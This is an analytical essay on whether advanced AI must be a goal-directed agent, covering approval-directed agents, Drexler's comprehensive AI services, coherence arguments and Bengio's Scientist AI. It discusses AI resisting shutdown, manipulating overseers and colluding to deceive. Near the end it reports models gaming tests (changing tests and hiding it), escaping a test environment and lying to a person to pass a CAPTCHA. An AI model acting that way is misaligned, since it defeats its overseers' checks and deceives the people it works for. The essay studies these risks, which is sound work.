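In its simplest form, approval-direction uses the same loop with a different question. A program asks a question-answering tool how Hugh would rate an action, from 0 to 1, after thinking about it for a few hours. It repeats this for every possible action and takes the one with the highest rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines the target as how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

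Hugh does not have to rate anything. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would say if he had far more time, help or computing power than any real reviewer has. Christiano thought mistakes would do less damage in Arthur than in a goal-directed system. If the baker gives a goal-directed system the wrong goal, it has a reason to hide problems from her, since she would otherwise correct it. If Arthur has learned from a bored overseer who rated actions carelessly, it does mediocre work, and somebody soon notices. Arthur would also accept changes to its own design whenever Hugh approved of them.

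One drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that Hugh would recognise as good. In chess, Hugh might never see the point of the best move. Christiano answered that Hugh could judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, and that billions of them, made well, could produce play far better than Hugh's own. He also proposed making the overseer more capable in stages, with help from earlier agents. The approach is plausible for tasks that divide into steps a person can judge, but Christiano was only "cautiously optimistic" that it would be as useful as a goal-directed agent in general.

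Hugh also has to rate actions in the right way. Christiano imagined a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh could give an unnecessary detour a rating $d$ that is only slightly below 1. Arthur then takes the detour if

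$$0.99\,d + 0.01 > 0.99$$

which requires $d$ to be above about 0.99. Hugh could also rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing an uncertain bridge always scores badly.

A more serious objection is that a powerful search could find actions that fool Hugh. One critic imagined Arthur describing every possible action to a perfect simulation of Hugh, and argued that Arthur would find a description that brainwashed him into approving. Christiano replied that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions, and that judging single actions leaves less room for manipulation than judging long sequences. This reply helps, but it makes safety depend on Hugh staying smarter than Arthur as Arthur improves.

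Christiano thought the most important open question was whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could avoid having internal goals. Arthur might need to plan in order to predict Hugh well, for example by choosing calculations because they would improve the prediction. Christiano suggested that Arthur could choose its calculations by Hugh's approval too. This can't go on forever, because predicting Hugh's approval also takes calculation, but he pointed out that goal-directed systems likewise rest on simple steps that nobody chooses for a purpose. He was less confident about systems that developers find by searching among designs and testing how they behave, because an agent that earned approval in every test might still be pursuing something else.

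The evidence on automation bias also points to a practical difficulty. Christiano's definition refers to what Hugh would think after careful reflection, but the approval data that are easiest to collect are quick clicks by busy people. A system that learned from the 97% of requests that coders accept could become very good at predicting what tired people let through. Developers would need ratings from people who had studied the actions carefully, which would bring back much of the work that approval-directed agents were supposed to avoid.

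Still, the proposal is a good answer to the claim that any system that acts repeatedly must have a long-range goal. Arthur acts repeatedly, but it chooses each action only by how that action would be judged.

### Where the goal lies

One way to locate the goal in a loop is to change one part at a time and see whether the results change direction.

| Arrangement | Where most of the goal lies | What would change it |
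|---|---|---|
| A program executes the answers | The wrapper, which repeats the goal in each question | Editing the question |
| A person approves without checking | Officially the user; in practice also the standard by which the tool ranks its answers | Real checking, or a different standard |
| A population's behaviour trains the system | The feedback signal, such as time spent using it | A different measure, followed by retraining |
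| An approval-directed agent | The overseer's judgment, as the agent predicts it | Better ratings, or a different overseer |

If the baker changes her question from profit to waste and the advice changes to match, the goal came from her question. If the advice still favours profit, or favours whatever keeps her subscribed, some of the goal came from the tool's training. The question and the training can both shape the advice. For example, a developer may have trained a language model on users' ratings before the baker puts it in her loop, so its advice may help her profits but also be slanted towards what she likes to hear.

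The baker can test for this by comparing the advice with her accounts, but a driver can't easily check a navigation app's advice in the same way. The goal of keeping people using the app may not appear anywhere in its code, and each recommendation may look reasonable. To find that goal, an investigator would need the company's records of which versions it tried, what it measured and which versions it kept.

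## Could many specialised services replace a general agent?

Bostrom also had an economic objection to tool AI. He argued in *Superintelligence* that writing ordinary software for more and more jobs would not remove the need for general intelligence, because a modern economy contains far too many kinds of task. Some tasks would change and new ones would appear before programmers finished. Software that could learn new tasks on its own and notice which ones needed doing would therefore be a great advantage. It would have to learn, reason and plan across many fields, which is what Bostrom meant by general intelligence. He thought software development was the most important task to automate, because a system that can write software may be able to improve itself.

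Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology and a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, agreed that an economy would need a general ability to take on new tasks, but denied that any single agent had to have it. He instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including the task of developing new services.

The full version of the argument, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), came out in January 2019, but Drexler had shared the text as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, and says they were widely read. Drexler also presented the case in a 2018 talk of the same name at a conference in London. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), traces the vision back to 1988, when Drexler and Mark Miller proposed building computing systems out of small modules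 that provide services to one another. Drexler's terminology shifted during the writing, so the 2019 wording may differ from what readers saw in 2016.

### How a set of services could be general

In his argument, Bostrom treats learning a task and performing it as abilities of the same system, as they are in a person. Drexler pointed out that AI developers routinely separate them. A company can train a translation program, release a fixed copy that learns nothing more, and replace it later with a better one. It can also pool experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, which send in recordings of millions of miles a day and all receive the improved software. Even people can perform without learning, since a brilliant scientist who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be brilliant that afternoon.

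The general ability could therefore lie in the development process while each of its products stayed narrow. Drexler expected this to happen gradually. If AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing networks and building test sets. Each automated task then speeds up work on the rest. Neural architecture search was an early example, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

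Eventually, a customer who needed a new service would ask for one. Other services would interpret the request, ask questions, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", as filling the role of the "G" in AGI, for "general".

The collection also needs a way to send each request to the right service. Drexler suggested describing requests and services by vectors, or lists of numbers, as neural networks already do for words and pictures. If $q$ is the vector for a request and $k$ the vector for a service, a common measure of how well they match is

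$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\|q\|\,\|k\|}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for law, and a request has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A legal translator at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, while a general translator at (1, 0) scores only 0.6. If no service scores high enough, the request goes to a service that trains a new program. If that fails too, it goes to a slower and more expensive research service. Real systems use far more dimensions, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba was already matching customers with products in this way on a scale of billions.

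Training specialised services as they are needed is a good answer to Bostrom's point that there are too many tasks, since nobody has to write all the programs in advance. It is a weaker answer to his point that tasks change. A service that takes a month to train is not much use for a job that will be gone in a week, and a system that could learn the job from a short explanation would be more useful.

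### Bounded tasks and long-range goals

Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Drexler replied that this applies only to goals about the indefinite future. A program whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from owning more computers next year, however intelligent it is. Developers also have a reason to limit a program to its task, because computation spent on anything else costs money.

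A bounded task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything it could reach into chess-playing equipment.

A simple model shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose that a service has $T$ hours for a job, and that it could spend $c$ of them acquiring computers that would make it $m$ times faster. This pays only if $m(T-c)$ is greater than $T$, or in other words if

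$$T > \frac{mc}{m-1}$$

If a service needs three hours to get extra computers that double its speed, getting them saves time only on jobs that would otherwise take more than six hours. A program that has two seconds to translate a page has no use for them, but one that has two years to oversee a building project does. Drexler's argument is therefore very strong for short tasks, but for long ones safety depends on something else, such as a budget that the service cannot change.

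Drexler did not object to agents as such. He expected services to include stable agents built for particular jobs, like driving a car. He thought AI development could produce an agent that rewrites itself and pursues broad goals in the world, but did not need one. His example of what to avoid was a reinforcement learner with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

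### A factory as a chain of services

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. One service discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the result into technical requirements. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores them, using a library of earlier work. *The Platform*, one of Drexler's later essays, extends the sequence through development, production and deployment to adaptation, meaning changes based on experience. For a company that wants a factory for bicycle frames, the chain might look like this.

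| Stage | What the services do | What a person decides | What needs coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Interview the managers and describe what they want | What to make, where, and at what cost | Wishes that conflict, such as cheap machines and quiet ones |
| Specification | Turn the description into measurable requirements | Whether the requirements match what the company meant | Limits that all the later services have to share |
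| Design | Generate, simulate and score layouts | Which mix of cost and risk to accept | Layout, floor strength, power and ventilation |
| Review | Look for faults and predict what workers and neighbours will object to | Whether to go ahead, and whether to grant permits | Corrections that affect other parts of the design |
| Construction | Order materials, schedule crews and direct machines | Large payments and changes to the design | Deliveries, weather and the order of work |
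| Operation | Run the machines, detect faults and propose upgrades | Whether to adopt an upgrade | Maintenance and production |

Drexler thought people would stay involved in the early stages of designing a factory because finding out what they want is part of the job. A service that didn't ask them would finish sooner but design the wrong factory. People have less reason to stay involved in construction, where most decisions are routine and waiting for approval leaves crews idle.

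Coordination gets harder as the number of services grows. Six services form 15 pairs that may need to exchange information, and 20 services form 190. Engineers keep this manageable by agreeing on simple interfaces. The layout service needs the floor's weight limit, for example, but not the structural service's calculations. But if the best press is too heavy for the floor, something has to decide whether to strengthen the floor or choose another press, and neither service can do that alone.

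### Would an integrated system do better?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

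One reason is that some work is hard to divide between services. To write his comments, Ngo relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would form that impression and pass it to another to do the writing. The same problem arises with the factory. An experienced engineer may sense that a layout will be hard to clean, but that knowledge is lost if the specification has no place for it.

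Ngo also argued that the best way to divide a job may be one that people cannot understand. Networks trained on a whole task, from raw input to final output, were already beating systems in which people had designed the intermediate steps. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, came to the same conclusion. Shah expected services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, but thought a single agent would later outperform them at most tasks.

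Drexler accepted that a service could be opaque inside, as long as developers controlled its task, information and resources. He also argued that specialisation is useful even within a single network. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which specialised during training. But this example supports Ngo's view at least as much, because nobody chose how the work was divided among the experts. Ngo did not object to modules in general, but he doubted that modules whose roles people specify could compete. Drexler's case for safety requires people to know what each service is for.

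In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) wondered about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which presumably comes from knowing something about thousands of subjects. According to Drexler, a system can have such broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. An ideal translator would use knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives to translate. This is a convincing argument that a system with broad knowledge can have narrow goals. But if every good service needs the same broad understanding, building it once would probably take fewer resources, and Ngo expected services with similar needs to merge for this reason.

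Hanson thought the critics were overestimating how much would merge. He compared the question to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to do in-house whatever they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, but for other work smaller firms are usually more efficient. Marx and Engels expected giant monopolies to absorb whole industries, but most scholars now think that unregulated firms would not grow so large. Hanson saw the same mistake in beginners who underestimate how hard it is to build large software without much structure. The comparison is useful but limited, because a developer that has trained one very capable model can use it for any number of jobs at little extra cost, while a firm cannot copy its best employee into every department.

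Dividing work so that people can check it also takes time. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey estimated that having people check each part of the search for a cancer cure might delay it by hours to months. He had not found a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but the cancer example came close enough to worry him.

### Does coordination require an agent?

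Ngo thought that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would itself require a broad understanding of the world. An overseer trained to do this could be dangerous, since it could use every service it directed to pursue any goal it had. It would probably also need to work for long periods to carry out complex plans, so a time limit would offer little protection. Ngo guessed that Drexler would describe the overseer as a set of bounded services too. Drexler does describe it this way, with consulting users, choosing services, supplying resources and monitoring quality as separate tasks that have to finish without undue cost or delay.

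At the factory, one service could plan the coming week and another could compare the past week's progress with the plan, while a manager approved any changes. Each service would finish in minutes, but the project's records would preserve the goal from week to week, so together the services could pursue it for two years. Drexler argued that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one large agent. That is true of a market, where competing firms follow no common plan, but less obviously true of services that all work for one client on one project. Drexler himself said that avoiding agent-like behaviour among interacting services needed further study.

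Like Sotala, Ngo expected AI to take over the management of companies once a chief executive could no longer improve on its decisions. A company might then combine its AI services into a single system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler did not think competition would force companies to go that far. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list in moments. Leaders can also approve a quick response in advance, as in American nuclear strategy, and people with authority usually want to keep it. These are good reasons for leaders to retain the final choice, but an executive who always picks the first option on the list has little more real control than a tired reviewer.

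### Would people build general agents anyway?

Alexander observed that if systems like today's, which only advise people, are less effective than agents, there will be pressure to build agents eventually. He knew that Drexler disagreed but did not understand why. Drexler argued that services could do anything useful that a general agent could, including developing new abilities, so the agent would offer its owner very little extra. This argument depends on services being about as good as the agent, which Ngo and Shah disputed.

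Drexler nevertheless wrote that so many people wanted to build AGI that somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make that easier. He hoped that services would come first, so that defenders would have highly capable systems for detecting threats and planning responses before a dangerous agent appeared. Defenders could also give those systems far more resources than the agent had.

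Ngo expected unified agents to eventually overtake the services, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve themselves. He thought it unwise to count on the whole world agreeing not to build such agents. The order in which services arrive also matters, because those that help attackers may come before those that help defenders. Finding a software flaw is a well-defined problem, and a computer can check the answer. Deciding how a country should respond to thousands of such flaws takes broad judgement and the cooperation of many organisations, and a protective service has no effect until those organisations adopt it.

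### General models and divided work in 2026

Alexander explained Drexler's forecast by saying that nobody could ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket. In 2026 people can ask the same model about both. A few large language models translate, write software, summarise contracts and tutor students, and nobody had to commission a separate service for each. Drexler, who often used translation as his example of a bounded service, had not anticipated models like these. Their range supports Bostrom's view that software able to take on new tasks has a great advantage, and Ngo's view that services with similar needs would merge.

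Drexler was right about how AI systems would learn, though. Developers usually train a model, release a fixed version and later replace it with a better one. A model can pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples, which weakens Drexler's sharp division between learning and performance, but it does not retain what it learned after the session ends unless other software saves notes. AI also helps build AI, as when Anthropic's staff use Claude Code. Improvement comes from a development process involving many people and programs, as Drexler expected, and not from one program rewriting itself in isolation.

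Much of the work also reaches the models as separate, limited tasks. An insurer might use one request to read a claim form, another to check the policy and a third to draft the reply. Each request can have its own instructions and permissions, although the same model answers all of them. A coding agent can likewise hand parts of a job to temporary copies of itself. In such cases a "service" is a temporary role for a general model, whereas Drexler usually meant a system developed for the purpose.

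Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells both AI services and agents. His praise is compatible with the issue's headline, "My agents are working. Are yours?", because even a coding agent is a product that a company develops, tests, sells and replaces. Drexler's view of agents as one product among many has held up well. His claim that general agents would offer little extra value looks weaker, since customers readily use one agent for many kinds of work.

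Some companies still favour specialisation. Clark quotes one, Noeri, which wants to build many small models that each suit a particular place, people or problem. Noeri says a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform the leading large ones. If this is true of many tasks, the overseer may not need to be the most capable system, which would ease one of Ngo's worries. But Noeri is describing its own research, and a small model may do well mainly because it can call on large ones.

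Drexler still holds that people can use very capable AI without giving it a general agent's freedom. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (published by January 2026), a retrospective on two years of his essays, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and argues that structured workflows can steer superintelligent abilities without any autonomous agent pursuing its own agenda. The insurer's arrangement is a modest example of such a workflow. It supports the claim that people can work this way, but doesn't establish that they will. In 2019 Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and his argument now depends more on the prescriptive part.

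Using one model in many roles also weakens a safeguard that Drexler relied on. He argued that services could check one another, and that they would struggle to collude to deceive people if they differed in their training, knowledge and purposes. Suppose four reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in the factory's design. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the figure could be close to 30%. The company could use reviewers from several developers, but models trained on much the same text may still miss the same flaws.

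## Whom did the argument persuade, and why did others reject it?

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate of it. He gave his reasons at greater length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and most of them are about what experts thought rather than how tools behave.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

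In 2012 Karnofsky wondered why so few people with relevant expertise supported the Singularity Institute. He assumed they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. None of the Institute's supporters had explained well to him why advanced AI should take the form of agents, while his friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool AI intuitive. His best guess was that the experts' unspoken objection had something to do with tools and agents.

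Karnofsky gave up that guess over the next three years. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but had no particular reasons to dismiss them. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*. Instead, the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving AI systems objectives that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 reinforced his change of view.

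Karnofsky took the absence of his argument from the debate as a sign that the distinction between tools and agents might not be important at all. That inference seems too strong. If most researchers had hardly thought about these risks, as he came to believe, their silence is little evidence of whether a tool would be safe or would stay a tool.

He also had a technical reason. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Combining it with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) also made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers, which he had previously guessed would generally be possible. He had known in 2012 that both difficulties could arise but thought them unlikely.

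The claim that agents are easier to build differs from Gwern's claim that they perform better. If agents are only easier to build, a developer in a hurry might build one even when a tool would work just as well. But a system that learned by reinforcement can still leave every action to a person, so the loss of transparency is probably the bigger problem for Karnofsky's proposal. He did not abandon the proposal completely, and said only that he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He did not include competition among his reasons, although Tallinn had pressed him on it in 2011.

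### Intelligence, autonomy and the field's default

At least one AI researcher made an argument close to Karnofsky's. In December 2014 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote that popular fears of AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. He considered cleverness and will entirely different things, and thought people were wrong to assume that a clever enough computer will form its own goals and act on them. He compared AI to a calculator, which does not start doing sums for its own purposes.

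This objection works against anyone who thinks that autonomy comes with intelligence, but not against Gwern, who expected people to add autonomy themselves because it is profitable. Google, for example, gave its cooling system direct control to save labour, which didn't require the system to have a will of its own.

Etzioni's separation was also hard to express in the vocabulary many safety researchers used. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, adopted a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. By that definition, a system that answers every question correctly is intelligent only if we treat answering as its goal. They discussed tools in two paragraphs under the heading "Alternate Views".

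In the first paragraph, Everitt and colleagues report Drexler's view that increasingly automated AI research could become superhuman without containing an agent. In the second, they cite Bostrom and Gwern for the worry that people may not be able to resist building an agent even if a safe tool is possible, especially when several organisations compete. They add that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even though each part is specialised. They do not mention Gwern's other claim, that agents learn better. They also treat giving a specialised tool more general abilities as a step toward making it an agent, but these are separate changes. For example, a language model that can discuss any subject but only answers questions has become more general without becoming an agent.

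Their treatment of oracles is more practical. They cite Stuart Armstrong and others for the view that oracles may be safer than other kinds of AGI, and note that almost any AGI can become an oracle if its owners restrict its contact with the world. One suggestion was to encrypt the system so that its outputs are also encrypted, and a person with the key decides which ones to read. They think confining a highly intelligent system might be infeasible, but that confinement could still be useful for more limited systems. By May 2018 the economic argument had entered the academic literature as a reason to doubt tools, but nobody had tested it.

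### Does consistent behaviour imply a goal?

Etzioni had asserted that a system can be intelligent without having goals. In a series of posts around the end of 2018, Rohin Shah tried to refute a well-known mathematical argument that intelligent systems must have them.

Shah began by asking what it means to pursue a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and looks ahead to find the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically under the usual rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making lines and loses to almost anyone. We would say that only the first was trying to win. For Shah, a system is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new situations by asking what would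 best achieve some goal.

The mathematical argument concerns consistency. Suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap to a drink they like better. A trader can take them from tea to juice, from juice to coffee and from coffee back to tea, leaving them with the drink they started with and three cents less. Coherence arguments generalise this to the claim that anyone who wants to avoid such losses must choose as if maximising expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

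1. A superintelligent system would not leave itself open to losses that humans could notice.
2. So it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility.
3. A maximiser of expected utility pursues goals, and will therefore gather resources and resist being switched off.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (December 2018), Shah accepted the first two steps and rejected the third, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

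$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot would in fact do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Over 100 steps the twitching robot scores 100, the highest possible total. A robot that stopped twitching for ten steps to make coffee would score 90. So the twitching robot perfectly maximises expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. We wrote the function to fit the behaviour, so it gives no information about the robot's goals or what it would do if someone tried to turn it off.

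The method is to score whole histories instead of outcomes. The person in the drinks example loses money for nothing only if they care solely about which drink they end up with. We don't call someone irrational for paying for three rides on a merry-go-round, though they also finish where they started with less money.

Shah agreed that nobody would build an intelligent system that just twitches. But he pointed out that this is a fact about what people build, so an argument that relies on it is no longer purely mathematical. Richard Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and argued that the theorems people cite do not exist, which would also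 undermine the second step.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended the weaker claim that consistency may push systems toward goals even if it does not logically require them. A system that already has some preferences about outcomes does worse by its own standards whenever its choices conflict, which gives it (or its developers) a reason to remove the conflict. This seems plausible for a system that starts out with some goals, but it doesn't apply to the twitching robot.

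A later reply to Shah is that training usually rewards results, so it would weed out a system that preferred to go in circles. That is probably true of most reinforcement learning, but it supplies the premise that Shah said was missing. The argument must show that a system has preferences about outcomes, and then show what a capable system of that kind will do. Shah's point is that consistency theorems cannot show the first, though facts about training might. The dispute was still going in 2026, when posts that linked to *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* included *Chess bots do not have goals* and *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*.

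### Why people might build goal-directed systems anyway

Shah thought it quite likely that a superintelligent system would have goals by default, and he discussed the reasons in January 2019.

| Reason to expect goal-directed AI | Shah's response |
|---|---|
| People have goals and want AI to help achieve them | Only the person and the AI together need to pursue the goal. The person could set a task each morning, and the AI could plan for that day and no further |
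| Pursuing a goal can turn up methods that no person would think of, as AlphaGo did | A good argument, but other designs might also surpass people, such as one that learns how humans reason and does it for longer |
| Reinforcement learning trains systems to maximise reward | Systems of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and their training covered single episodes |
| Humans, and perhaps animals, are intelligent and pursue goals | Evolution produced all of them, and developers can use other methods |
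| A system with a known goal is easier to predict | Being able to predict that it will succeed is no comfort if the goal is slightly wrong |

He considered this a separate dispute from the one over tools and agents, because he thought a system could act without approval and still have no goal of its own. His example was a system that imitates a person. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, doubted that such a system would have no goal. To imitate a goal-directed person in a situation the training data does not cover, the system has to work out what would serve that person's goal, which looks a lot like having the goal.

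Shah answered that if he switched from one goal to another and his assistant switched with him, the assistant had never really been aiming at the first. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on whether the assistant is still learning, as Shah had assumed. If developers train it while Shah is pursuing the first goal and then release a fixed copy, the copy may keep pursuing that goal after he has dropped it. Developers usually release fixed models, so the safety of an imitator depends partly on whether it has learned to check what its user wants now.

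Shah's response on reinforcement learning has held up less well than the others. He considered the obvious way to train an AI chief executive, which would be to let it run a company many times and reward the runs that went well. If training took 1,000 runs of five years each, it would require 5,000 years of running companies. He doubted that a system could learn the job from shorter pieces of experience, because existing systems generalised badly.

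Developers have since trained language models on large numbers of shorter tasks, and the models can now finish much longer ones. METR, which tracks how well AI systems complete long tasks, has measured exponential growth in their performance. Those tasks are still far shorter than running a company for five years. But Shah himself later said that just scaling up deep reinforcement learning had a better chance of producing very capable AI than he had thought when he wrote the posts, and that this made him think goal-directed systems were more likely. Karnofsky changed his view in the same direction for much the same reason.

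Shah (2019) wanted a search for alternatives and suggested three in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. The first was a system that carries out spoken instructions with enough common sense not to stop its user from changing them. The second was Christiano's idea of AI that accepts correction. The third was a version of Drexler's services in which one system plans for an hour and another carries out the next step. Shah said he did not know how to build such systems, but that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

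In the discussion under the post, Dai was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals. He argued that goal-directed agents are efficient by nature and come with a body of theory, while an alternative has to be made both safe and competitive, and competition might push it back toward being an agent. He added that alternatives that keep a person in charge inherit the person's weaknesses, such as vulnerability to manipulation. Shah accepted most of this but replied, on efficiency, that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is worth less than it appears, and he hoped to convince everyone involved of that. His hope depends on developers agreeing about the size of the risk, and in 2026 they disagree.

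### A scientist without goals

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, proposed two additions to Shah's list: an oracle that never considers what effect its answers will have, and a detailed model of the world that people could browse like an encyclopedia. The most developed modern defence of tools, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that resembles a combination of the two. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is one of the founders of deep learning.

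The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. Instead of choosing the theory that fits best, the system would weigh the answers of all the plausible ones. If $T_i$ are the theories, $D$ is the data and $a$ is some proposed action, the probability of harm is

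$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_i P(T_i \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T_i)$$

Suppose an AI agent tries to change the software that runs a hospital's ventilators. One theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that the change is harmless. Another, with a probability of 10%, implies a 30% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is therefore 3%. If the hospital accepts no more than 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the change. A system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

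Bengio and colleagues expect the system to be used as a guardrail for agents, in scientific research, and in designing safer AI. They also argue that it could work out which experiment would be most informative, so that science would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. This directly answers Gwern's argument from active learning, and it is a good answer wherever people can carry out the experiments themselves.

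The more difficult task is to keep goals out. The plan relies on several measures together:

- The training objective does not depend on anything that the system's answers bring about in the world.
- The objective has a single best solution, namely the correct probabilities, so the system has no room to choose between equally good answers for a purpose of its own.
- The system carries no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time.
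- Its forecasts can describe an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

A bank example shows why it matters whether a system predicts the real world or an imagined one in which nobody sees its forecast. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if no forecast is published. If a trusted system announces a 5% chance, customers stay calm and the chance remains 5%. If it announces 60%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 60%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system designed only to make accurate forecasts about the real world could give either one. The question of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast has only one correct answer, 5%. However, people do see the forecast, and when any announcement would change the outcome, an answer that is correct about the imagined world may be wrong about the real one.

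Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because it would get closer to the single best solution. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. However, the guarantee applies to the ideal solution, which a real neural network only approximates. A planner inside the network could answer nearly every question accurately and a few inaccurately, which would barely affect its score. Bengio and colleagues also expect honest theories to beat theories with hidden agendas, but Christiano's argument about the universal prior suggests that a theory containing agents can sometimes have the advantage, at least when computing time is unlimited.

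The guardrail design does better against the argument from speed. If a machine takes 0.05 seconds per decision and a person takes five, removing the person multiplies output by 101. If the guardrail also took 0.05 seconds, removing it would only double output, so an owner would have much less reason to remove it.

The Scientist AI proposal does nothing to stop an owner from building an agent out of the system. A short program could use the system to estimate how likely each action is to raise profits, then carry out the one likeliest to do so, like Tallinn's "master" program. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their proposal would prevent companies from building agents. They offer it partly as protection in case society builds agents anyway, and hope that researchers and policymakers will prefer the safer path.

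### Does training for success create drive?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot get an obedient tool just by wanting one, because they grow an AI's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. On this account, training that makes an AI more effective also tends to make it more driven. An AI that learns to solve hard problems learns to keep going and to find ways around obstacles, and it may apply those habits where nobody wanted them.

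Their examples come from real models. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the values a test expected, or changed the test, rather than solving the problem. Some users said it also hid this from them. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to repair a broken test. In an earlier test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

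These cases make Etzioni's comparison with a calculator look poor, because the models chose means that their developers did not ask for and sometimes deceived people. But in each case somebody had given the model a task, and it was trying to complete that task or appear to. None of the cases shows a model with an aim that lasts from one task to the next, which the book's argument requires. The models were also working with software or people, so the cases are weaker evidence about a system that has learned only to explain a fixed body of data.

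Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the debate. Their complaint is not entirely fair to the supplement, which cites specific incidents. It is a stronger objection to the inference from a model that cheats on a test to one that would resist its makers.

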